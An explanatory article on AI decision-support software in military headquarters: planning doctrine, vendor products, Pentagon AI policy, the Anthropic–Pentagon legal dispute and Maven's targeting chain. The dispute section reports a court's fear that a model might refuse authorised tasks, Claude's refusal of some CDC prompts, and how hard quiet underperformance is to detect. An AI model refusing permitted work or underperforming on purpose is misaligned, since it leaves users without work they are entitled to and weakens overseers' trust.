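# AI decision-support software for military command, and the idea of an AI commander

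## Command, military staffs and decision-support software

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses artificial intelligence to gather, analyse and present information or recommendations to military decision-makers. Armed forces have had simpler decision aids for decades. The newer systems take in far more data and do more of a headquarters' work, such as picking out possible targets in imagery, matching weapons to tasks, drafting plans and formatting orders. The best-known American example is Maven Smart System, a targeting tool. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also lists systems in Ukraine, Israel and China.

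As software takes over more of the work between receiving a battlefield report and issuing an order, some people have begun to ask whether it could or should command. The answer depends a good deal on what "command" means, and armies use the word in a fairly specific sense.

### Command, control and staff

*Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's basic manual on command, defines it as the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment. This authority belongs to one person, not to a headquarters or an organisation. It comes with responsibility for whatever subordinates do or fail to do, and for their health, morale and discipline. A commander may delegate by authorising someone to make decisions within stated limits without approval for each one, but remains answerable to the next commander up for the result.

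Control is the regulation of forces so that they carry out the mission as the commander intends. It includes collecting, storing and passing on information, and calculating measurable quantities such as how fast a column moves, how much fuel it burns and how long a unit needs before it can start. Army doctrine treats command as mainly an art and control as mainly a science. This division is rough, but it suggests that software fits most easily into control.

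The staff does much of the work of control. Its officers and soldiers gather information, prepare plans, write orders and keep neighbouring units informed. A staff officer may draft an order that moves several thousand people, but the draft has no force until someone with authority issues it. Staff officers do issue some orders themselves, in the commander's name and within limits the commander has set. The commander remains responsible for choosing the plan, accepting the risk to soldiers' lives and providing leadership, which the Army describes as a mixture of example, persuasion and compulsion. Rank alone is rarely enough to lead, because part of a commander's authority comes from the people under command, who grant it based on the commander's experience, character and reputation.

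### From a mission to an order

The US Army's standard method for turning a mission into an order is the military decision-making process (MDMP). Its seven steps appear below in the order given in *Staff Organization and Operations*, an older U.S. Army staff manual. In an invented example, a division tells one of its brigades, about four thousand soldiers, to seize a river crossing by dawn on Thursday so that the rest of the division can follow.

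1. Receipt of mission produces information and a first small decision. The staff collects maps, the division's order and up-to-date estimates of the brigade's own condition. The commander decides how to divide the time before Thursday and whether to shorten the process, and a warning order tells the battalions to get ready.
2. Mission analysis produces mostly information. The staff studies the enemy, the terrain, the weather and the civilians near the river, lists what the brigade lacks (boats, say), and separates facts from assumptions. That the bridge can carry tanks may be either. The commander then decides on the purpose of the operation and gives guidance for planning.
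3. Course-of-action development produces options. A course of action (COA) is one possible plan, setting out who does what, where, when and why. Plan A rushes the bridge at night. Plan B sends infantry over in boats six kilometres to the north, to take the bridge from behind.
4. Course-of-action analysis produces information about the options. The staff wargames each plan, with an officer playing the enemy and answering every move. Plan B may turn out to leave the infantry on the far bank for five hours without tanks.
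5. Course-of-action comparison sets the plans side by side against agreed criteria and ends in a recommendation.
6. Course-of-action approval is the decision. The commander picks a plan, changes it or sends the staff back to work.
7. Orders production puts the decision into instructions: which battalion crosses first, what the artillery fires at and when, who brings up the fuel.

Some of the deciding happens before step 6, so a person who keeps only that step leaves part of the decision to the machine. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook for junior leaders, places the choice of evaluation criteria in mission analysis, before any plan exists. If those criteria put speed far above casualties, they strongly favor Plan A before anyone has drawn it up. In the handbook's process, the commander also analyzes the mission separately from the staff,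 as a frame of reference for judging the staff's work quickly. A commander who takes the whole analysis from software loses that check.

Real staffs plan much less thoroughly than the diagram shows. The Center for Army Lessons Learned reported in 2015 that trainers had seen units lose much of their ability to do detailed planning over the previous decade. More recently, *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), a paper on planning for large-scale combat, describes division staffs that typically go straight from developing a plan to choosing targets, with no course-of-action analysis in between. Others try to develop and test a plan in one meeting, which fails because the plan must be finished before it can be tested. A division's plans cell has nine posts on paper, and Harrell estimates that with proper manning it needs about two days for the full process. Harrell considers it unrealistic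 to do all of it every day for several courses of action.

Staffs also forget things. In *Planning*, Pitts (2025), a retired colonel, recalls the last rehearsal for an airborne battalion's night attack at a training area in Germany. Four companies had to follow the same route to the objective. When the commander called for final questions, a company commander asked what order they would go in, which the senior officers had overlooked.

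This is the baseline for any claim about planning software. A tool that does the fourth step adequately when a tired staff would have skipped it might be worth having, even if a good staff with two free days would do it better. But the tool could also produce a polished plan that makes it harder to notice that nobody tested it.

### Commander's intent

The commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the end state the commander wants. It lets subordinates act without further orders when the plan fails in contact with the enemy. It may also name key tasks, such as holding certain ground. The U.S. Army wants it to be no longer than a brief paragraph and simple enough for soldiers two levels down to remember.

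For the river, it might read: "By dawn on Thursday, the division needs a crossing that can carry tanks and that enemy guns cannot hit. The bridge is the most likely place, but any usable site will do." If the enemy blows up the bridge on Wednesday night, a company commander who has lost radio contact and finds a firm, shallow ford upstream knows what to do, although the order never mentioned a ford. Army doctrine requires subordinates to use their initiative in such a case.

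U.S. Army doctrine traces this way of commanding to nineteenth-century Prussia, where reformers saw that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. It also cites the American paratroopers who landed in Sicily in July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered them far from their drop zones, but they knew what the landing was for, and small groups attacked whatever German or Italian positions they found nearby.

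Commanders write the intent paragraph of an order themselves, even when others write the rest. Field Marshal William Slim, who led British forces in Burma in the Second World War, recalled that dozens of operation orders went out in his name and that he drafted only the intent paragraph in each. Software that plans for a commander must also work from this paragraph, which leaves nearly everything important to the reader's understanding of the purpose.

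### The observe-orient-decide-act loop

The seven steps describe how a headquarters makes a plan. Military writers usually describe the contest between two headquarters using US Air Force colonel John Boyd's loop: observe, orient, decide, act. At the river, a drone films vehicles leaving the bridge (observe). The staff works out whether the enemy is withdrawing or setting a trap (orient). The commander brings the attack forward by six hours (decide), the battalions move (act), and the enemy's response starts the loop again. A side that completes the loop faster can leave its opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed.

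Decision-support software can help at each stage. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, say it contributes most to observing and orienting, where it sifts raw intelligence and assembles a picture of the situation. It can then generate, evaluate and rank courses of action to speed up the decision. Speed is the usual reason for wanting this software. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Gallitelli, an Italian Army major who broadly favours the technology, counts the relative speed and effectiveness of decisions among the most critical capabilities in war.

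Gallitelli also gives the best reason for caution about speed. In Vietnam the Pentagon measured progress by counting enemy dead, and units inflated the count to please their superiors. According to a history by General Douglas Kinnard that he cites, only 2 percent of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure of success. A faster loop would have sent the same false numbers to Washington sooner. Orienting is the hard part of the loop, and it depends on what people chose to count and whether they reported it honestly.

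### What makes software an AI decision-support system

Decision-support software dates from the 1970s, and early versions ran on hand-written rules. A program that computes an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed supports a decision, and always gives the same answer for the same inputs. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) distinguishes such automated tools from systems that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and whose steps from input to output are often hard to follow.

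There is no generally accepted definition of an AI-DSS. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco offer the most practical definition, a list of six functions. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the river.

| Function | What the software does | At the river |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in data of many kinds and links them in a constantly updated knowledge base | Combines drone video, reports on water depth and the positions of bridging lorries |
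| Generate | Produces information and suggestions to suit each user's role | Shows the intelligence officer likely enemy gun positions, and the supply officer which battalion will run short of fuel |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and workflows | An engineer sets up a screen that tracks the current and the state of the banks |
| Automate | Carries out routine steps that follow a decision | Drafts and sends the change of orders once the commander approves it |
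| Share | Passes the knowledge base to other authorised users, with filtering | An allied brigade sees the crossing sites but not the intelligence sources |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with other military systems | A fire mission reaches the artillery's own computers without retyping |

Under this definition a system must perform all six functions, so a program that only recognises vehicles in photographs would be only a component of an AI-DSS. The broader definition at the start of this section would count that program as an AI-DSS. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is concerned with tools that build in the most capable general-purpose AI models and act with increasing autonomy. Much of the demand comes from the operational level of war, between single battles and national strategy, where staffs plan campaigns. CSET's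 *AI for Military Decision Making* attributes this to commanders' need at that level to combine a great deal of information quickly to make life-and-death decisions.

"Decision support" is a slightly odd name for "automate" and "interface", since both come after the decision. These two functions matter for the difference between an AI-DSS and an autonomous weapon, which, once someone activates it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A gun on the far bank that fires by itself at any boat on the water is an autonomous weapon, while software that marks a suspected enemy battery, recommends a howitzer and waits for an officer to decide is an AI-DSS. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare the two by function, by effect on the decision to use force and by how much of the targeting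 cycle each covers.

The distinction between decision-support software and autonomous weapons is clear in principle. But when software finds the target, picks the weapon and sends the order, only a single human approval separates the two, and how much the distinction matters depends on what the person knows and considers before approving. The Patriot and Aegis air defences, in service since the 1980s, can work either way, because their operators can switch on a mode that engages incoming missiles automatically.

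### Several kinds of AI

"AI" in a headquarters may mean any of several techniques. An image classifier labels objects in pictures, and it may miss a tank under a kind of camouflage that was absent from its training data. An optimiser searches for the best schedule under stated limits, but if its fuel figures are a week old, the schedule will fit last week's supplies and may not fit current ones. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and the program may learn tactics that work only because of a fault in the simulator.

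A large language model (LLM) learns from huge amounts of text and produces text, code or plans on request. It typically fails by including an invented fact in a fluent paragraph. An agent is an AI model connected to tools so that it can carry out a multi-step task by itself. An early mistake can therefore lead it to send a message or change a database before anyone has read its output.

Wood and colleagues argue that people should stop debating "military AI" in general, because the systems vary and a criticism of one type will not always hold for another. They are right about technical faults. Evidence that a language model invents facts, for example, has no bearing on an aircraft scheduler. But some worries apply to different types of system because they concern the user. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong, can affect an officer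 reading a map label as much as one reading a drafted plan. Products also mix techniques. The American software company Palantir says its MetaConstellation product combines image recognition, text analysis and questions in plain English. An officer who gets a wrong answer from it may therefore have no idea which part produced the error.

### Two senses of "AI commander"

An AI commander is a system that issues orders on its own decision. It could come to do so in two quite different ways.

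In the formal sense, an AI becomes a commander when someone with the power to do so gives it authority to command. Current American doctrine leaves little room for this, since command belongs to an individual person. It is easier to imagine limited delegation, in which an officer lets a system reassign supply convoys among the battalions for twelve hours without asking, but remains responsible for every convoy. Whether that counts as command is partly a matter of definition, but the authority would be explicit and someone could look up its limits.

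Software can become the commander in the de facto sense without any change in the rules. Suppose a brigade's software recommends a crossing site, then an hour for the attack, then which battalion leads, and the commander approves each recommendation, as has happened every day that month. The commander still formally holds command, but the orders come from the software. Nadibaidze and colleagues have this kind of drift in mind when they warn that calling these systems "support" assumes too much, since some uses of them appear to diminish the human role.

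A high rate of approval would not be enough to prove that an AI had become the de facto commander, because people also accept good advice. One would also need to know whether the human commander had the time and independent information to refuse, and whether the commander ever refused bad advice. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. In the same post he praised AI tools for turning work that once took hours, sometimes days, into seconds. His commitment to human decisions rules out a formal AI commander, at least for the use of weapons, but the speed he praised is why a de facto one remains an open question.

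## The products and the terms on which they are sold

Decision-support software for a headquarters usually comes as a bundle. Its base is a data platform, which pulls reports, imagery, maps and supply records from separate systems and links them, so that a lorry filmed by a drone and the same lorry in a radio report are recorded as one vehicle. One or more AI models process that data. Officers ask questions and see results through an interface, now often a map with a chat window beside it. The vendor also sends engineers, who connect the customer's old databases and build screens for each part of the staff.

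The parts of these systems often come from different firms. Palantir sells two data platforms, Foundry and Gotham, and an Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) that connects language models to them. One of those models is Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national-security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Those partners had to accept Anthropic's usage policy, so a contract between a model maker and its partner can limit how a headquarters uses the model.

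### What the companies offer

The table compares seven products. The second column paraphrases the companies' claims. "None known" in the last column refers only to public tests, since armed forces may well have run classified ones.

| Product | What it is meant to do | Known buyers or users | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir AIP (US) | Connects language models to a force's own data; drafts options and intelligence reports | US armed forces; NATO bought the related Maven Smart System in 2025 | None known of the plans it drafts |
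| Scale AI Donovan (US) | Searches and summarises a headquarters' documents; lets staff build agents | US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, an early user | None known |
| Anduril Lattice (US) | Merges sensor feeds into one picture and directs drones and other machines | US Army, US Special Operations Command, US border agency | An internal Army security review of a prototype, 2025 |
| Thales Anticipe (France) | Supports planning in a headquarters | None confirmed | None known |
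| Systematic SitaWare (Denmark) | Shares maps, messages and orders between units; a newer module uses AI to sift intelligence | Danish, German and US armies, among others | None known of the AI module |
| Helsing Altra (Germany, start-up) | Links reconnaissance drones to strike weapons | Ukraine uses Helsing's drones; Altra's own buyers are less clear | None known |
| Comand AI Prevail (France, start-up) | Helps staff analyse orders and terrain and draft plans | None confirmed | None known |

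These products only partly compete, so an army could sensibly buy several of them. SitaWare began as ordinary command-and-control software and gained AI later. Lattice and Altra are mostly about sensors and weapons, and Prevail is aimed at staff officers who write plans.

The only outside review in the table concerns security. In September 2025 the US Army's chief technology officer warned in an internal memo that a prototype command system, built by a team under Anduril that included Palantir, was "very high risk" because the Army could not control who saw what or verify that the software was secure. The Army later said it had dealt with the problems. The review did not address whether the system helped anyone make better decisions.

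### Palantir's demonstration

Palantir has published demonstrations of how the parts of the bundle work together. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests*, which draws on Wired's reporting, describes one that runs from a first sighting to preparations for an attack.

1. The system alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite imagery.
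2. The analyst asks the chatbot what unit this might be. Judging by the pattern of equipment, it suggests an armoured battalion.
3. The analyst can ask for a closer look, for example from a reconnaissance drone.
4. The analyst asks for courses of action. The chatbot produces several, including an airstrike, long-range artillery and a tactical ground team.
5. The options go to a commander for approval.
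6. Once there is a plan, the software analyses the battlefield, generates routes for the troops and assigns jamming equipment to disrupt enemy communications.

The commander's decision comes at step 5, after the chatbot has named the enemy unit and drawn up the list of responses. The three responses that NDTV names all send something at the enemy, so a commander who would rather keep watching for another six hours has to think of that option without help. The sequence also goes from options to approval without a wargame, a shortcut that Harrell found in real division staffs too.

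Step 2 matters more than the options because everything afterwards depends on it, and decoys laid out like a battalion could produce the same pattern of equipment as a real one. The drone at step 3 is the safeguard, but the analyst has to ask for it. A tired analyst with a plausible answer on the screen has some reason not to, and a commander who receives three options may not find out that the analyst skipped the check.

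A demonstration is a prepared example, so it shows that the software can produce an answer at each step but not how often the answer is right. Measuring that would require testing the software on many sightings for which the correct answer is known, including decoys and damaged imagery. In another Palantir demonstration, from 2025, Claude wrote an intelligence report on Operation Spider's Web, a Ukrainian drone attack. This was a fairly easy subject for a language model because newspapers around the world had covered the attack in detail.

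### The claim of 36 percent faster planning

In *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page on the news site Defense One, Scale AI offers to cut strategic and operational planning time by 36 percent with AI agents. It refers to "real-world results" from Thunderforge, a Pentagon planning project, at the American commands for the Pacific and Europe.

It is hard to know what Scale AI timed, because the page gives no number of plans or staffs, no baseline, and no rule for when a plan counts as finished. The company offers more information in an eBook, but readers must first fill in a form with their employer, rank and job title. Whatever the eBook contains, the method is not open to inspection as a published trial's would be.

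If the figure held for a division, Harrell's estimate of about two days for the full planning process would fall to roughly 31 hours, a useful saving. But the result depends heavily on when the timing ends. Suppose a staff needs three hours to draft a course of action, while an agent drafts one in ten minutes but checking it takes two hours. The saving is 94 percent if timing ends with the draft, but 28 percent if it ends when an officer is willing to sign. A staff could also save time by arguing less about its assumptions, and that would look just as good in the statistics.

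A convincing test would give similar staffs the same mission, some with the tool and some without. It would include the time spent checking the tool's output, and the officers grading the plans would not know which ones were made with the tool. Scale AI also promises in its headline that staffs will test more courses of action. Testing more of them in less total time leaves less time for each, so a buyer should ask who or what did the testing.

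### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

The largest customer, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has told its officials to buy faster. In a memorandum of 9 January setting out the department's AI strategy, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). The memorandum set up seven projects, each under a single leader, with monthly progress reports and a first demonstration to users within six months.

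- Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. It comes closest to the work of command.
- Ender's Foundry speeds up AI-enabled simulation.
- Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence about an enemy into weapons "in hours not years".
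- Project Grant concerns deterrence, which it aims to make more dynamic and easier to measure.
- GenAI.mil gives commercial AI models to the department's three million soldiers and civilians.
- Enterprise Agents builds agents for office work.

Other orders in the memorandum affect what vendors must offer. The department wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying. It lists testing, evaluation and certification among the processes in which officials must clear away "blockers", and a monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The reasoning is explicit: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." (Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it.)

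The case for faster approval has some merit, because commercial models improve so quickly that a two-year process would leave soldiers with software far behind what their opponents could download. But these products have almost no independent tests on record, which is a poor basis for treating tests as an obstacle. The memorandum also ties future funding mainly to measures of usage and "mission impact". Impact is harder to measure than usage, just as progress in the Vietnam War was harder to measure than the body count.

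### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil has been widely used since the Pentagon launched it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini models. MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* reported more than a million individual users after two months. In July 2026, *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reported 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents. By late September, the platform had passed 2 million users in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). That is about two-thirds of its intended users. Graham also reported that the Pentagon's top AI officer rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament".

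New models have arrived more slowly than the announcements suggested. On 9 February the Pentagon announced a partnership to bring in OpenAI's ChatGPT. In June, OpenAI planned to start in July. On 1 September, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described the arrival of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok as an expansion beyond Gemini in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. Adding a new supplier is harder than updating an existing one, so this delay does not strictly break the 30-day rule, but it gives some idea of the usual pace.

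The user counts are weak evidence of what people do with the platform. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, an early account, reported that users liked it for memos, PowerPoint slides and award recommendations. Some doubted that it could do much more, and some officials worried about invented facts and leaks of sensitive information. To reduce invented facts, the Gemini version checks its answers against stored Google search results, but a few service members saw this as another way for bad information to get in. These tasks are very different from choosing a crossing site, but a captain who is used to having a chatbot write memos may find it natural to have one write the first draft of a plan.

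### Lock-in and the control of updates

A customer is locked in when leaving a supplier would be so difficult or costly that it stays with a worse or more expensive product. In a headquarters, much of the difficulty is work that no supplier bills for. The vendor's engineers might have built the brigade at the river a screen that combines data on bridging lorries, fuel and water depth, using the vendor's own system for naming and linking records. The language model behind the screen could be quick to replace, but rebuilding the links, the access rules and the staff's habits on another company's platform would take much longer.

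The 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil may also each need rework if the platform changes. One defence official, whom BGR quotes from the news site DefenseScoop, called the platform "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into". The US Army made a larger commitment in August 2025, when it combined 75 contracts into one agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The single agreement brings discounts and less paperwork, but makes it harder for the Army to leave Palantir.

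The Department of War's January memorandum requires programme managers to insist on modular systems, with interfaces documented well enough for another company to connect to them without the main contractor's help. This should make it easier to replace a model, but it will do less to change the habits of the people who use it.

A ban in 2026 gave a rough measure of how deeply Anthropic's model, Claude, was embedded in the US government. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon got six months to phase it out. The most likely explanation for the difference is that civil servants mostly used Claude as an office assistant, while the military had it inside classified systems and contractors' products.

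The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that a deployed Claude model is static. Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read the Pentagon's prompts. To change anything, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before it goes into use. The Pentagon decides whether to install it. Other suppliers may have different arrangements, especially where they run the software themselves.

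The power to refuse an update is limited when official policy holds that nobody should be working with a model that is months old. The 30-day target also leaves little time to discover that the new version handles an old task differently. For example, an agent that reliably drafted fuel tables with the previous model may start rounding the figures after an update, and a supply officer who has stopped checking the tables will not be looking for the change.

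### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. According to the order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The January memorandum then required similar wording in every AI contract. Anthropic's policy for defence customers already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, and the company agreed to drop all its remaining limits except those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

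Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued partly on engineering grounds, writing in emails to the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, Anthropic held that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

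The Pentagon answered that no supplier may hold a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, wrote in a four-page memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, and that the company wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Michael later traced this to a meeting in December 2025 where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time for any exception to one of its two limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) makes the case without mentioning sabotage. He argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system leaves commanders uncertain whether they can rely on it.

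The telephone call is the Pentagon's best point, because a commander with missiles on the way cannot wait for a company's lawyers. But a buyer who dislikes a contract term ordinarily buys from somebody else, and the Pentagon, which had other suppliers, went much further. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" to Anthropic's representatives and gave them three days to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. On the 27th, after Trump's order, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation reached Anthropic on 4 March. Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the draft contract that same day.

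Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly in its favour on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing, and had misused a statute about adversaries who sabotage or subvert military systems. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose its AI supplier. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) points out that the ruling left the designation under the other law in place.

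On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority noted that Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into Claude. It concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might design the model to refuse tasks that the department considers authorised and necessary (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that what matters under the law is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon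 designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. Lin was concerned with the government's motives and with whether Anthropic could tamper with a model already in use, which it cannot. The appeals judges were concerned with what the company might train into a model before delivery, which can happen. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. Testing before deployment ought to catch most such refusals, and Lin observed that the government had not explained in the record why testing would be insufficient. Slightly poor performance on a task is harder to catch than an open refusal.

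On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, it argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it,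 but the appeals ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

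## Finding targets and passing fire orders

Claude's most contested military use was inside Maven Smart System (MSS), the targeting software that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), distinguishes MSS from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme founded in 2017 that develops several kinds of military AI, including models that recognise objects in images. MSS puts their output and many other feeds on one map. "Maven" below means MSS unless the project is named.

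### One target, from image to fire order

Suppose an enemy howitzer battery is in an orchard across the river, within range of the bridge that the brigade must take by Thursday. A satellite photographs the orchard, a drone films the road beside it, and the images go into Maven as sensor data. US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, fed its version from 179 sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, says analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it. Putting everything on a single map saves much of that work, but it can hide how old each item is. The drone film may be from this morning, while the record listing the farmhouse by the orchard as empty may date from before the war.

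A computer-vision model then searches the images and draws a yellow box around anything it classes as a possible target. According to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated in 2026, Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer models may well do better. A single percentage also doesn't distinguish between missing the battery, which can then shell the crossing, and labelling a farmer's lorries as a battery, though these mistakes have very different consequences. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that classifiers can report a wrong label with high confidence.

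The enemy will try to cause both mistakes by hiding real guns under nets and branches and setting out wooden ones to attract fire. Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones for the front. In Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), he says automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because of camouflage.

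An analyst checks the label and matches it with other reports. A radar track of shells rising from the orchard would make a real battery much more likely. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, says language models can help by finding patterns over time in thousands of detections. The reports have to be independent, though. If somebody wrote "battery in orchard" after looking at the same satellite photograph, the map shows two entries based on one piece of evidence. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also worry that people will check less because they believe the software "already cross-checks everything".

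If the evidence holds up, the analyst nominates the battery, which puts it on a list of proposed targets for others to check and rank. The strike can still be unlawful even if every detection is correct, and better image recognition would not help in that case. The guns may be in the orchard, but two hundred villagers may be sheltering in the barn next to them, and the law of war limits the harm to civilians that an attacker may accept for a given military gain.

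Maven then pairs the target with a weapon. An algorithm proposes available units and ranks them by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. DefenseScoop (2026) reported a demonstration in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, made a detection with three clicks, moved it into a workflow and looked for the best unit to attack the target. The ranking is based only on information that someone has entered. A rocket launcher could therefore rank first because it is closest, even if the division is saving its last rockets for another target or the warhead would also destroy a nearby barn.

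The officer who approves or refuses a strike sees a label, a location and a recommended weapon, each of which depends on earlier choices by people and software. An officer with ten minutes to decide can ask when anyone last observed the target, but one who approves within thirty seconds is mostly trusting that other people did their jobs. Automation bias makes it more tempting to approve on trust.

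After approval, Maven sends the target information and the fire order to the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), the computer system the US Army and Marine Corps use to control their artillery. This avoids retyping errors that could send shells to the wrong place, but it also removes a person who might have noticed that the grid reference was in the middle of a village. If the target is an enemy battery, it may also have moved in the meantime. Maven can store the damage assessment, so if a drone operator wrongly reports that the guns were destroyed, the next planner starts from that report.

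### From a poor first test to every combatant command

Project Maven began with the narrower aim of helping analysts get through drone video that nobody had time to watch. Google worked on it until 2018, then withdrew after employees protested, and Palantir took its place. The Army at first assigned an intelligence brigade as the project's main contact, but Cukor wanted to connect intelligence with the units that fire the weapons. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how he found allies at the XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters for rapid deployments, in its commander, General Michael Kurilla, and an artillery officer, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan.

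In 2020 the corps started an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. According to General John Cogbill (MeriTalk, 2024), it was initially just a fires exercise, in which software picked out potential targets from surveillance data and soldiers passed them digitally to a shooter. The first test of Maven, in August 2020, did not go well. O'Callaghan described it as a demonstration of "the art of the possible", while one early sceptic in the ranks said the system didn't work.

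The corps improved the software in 90-day cycles timed to its exercises. The exercises progressed from basic simulations to live fire at practice targets, with company engineers working beside the soldiers. At least 21 companies took part. When a change in the weather made an algorithm less accurate, soldiers noticed and asked the developers for a fix. Operators sometimes switched algorithms off.

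By 2022 Maven was central to the corps's targeting. It had 20,000 active users across the US military by 2025, and by early 2026 every combatant command (the top headquarters for American operations in a region or a field such as transport) held licences, though this does not prove regular use. CSIS estimates that Maven now has roughly 80,000 users, but it relies on Palantir's own claim that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defence, Steve Feinberg, made Maven a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (Stenson, 2026) reports that the Army was adding Maven to training and education that same month.

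That training has to make up for a lot of missing experience. The soldiers who switched off a failing algorithm had worked with the system for years and could call on the people who wrote it. Staff at a headquarters that received its licence last winter have a better version of the software but know much less about when to distrust it.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known figure about Maven is that 20 people used it to do work that had required 2,000. The usual source is Probasco, by whose account a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the Scarlet Dragon exercises matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. Time-critical targets are those that a force must hit quickly, for instance because they are about to move. Many people regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in American military history.

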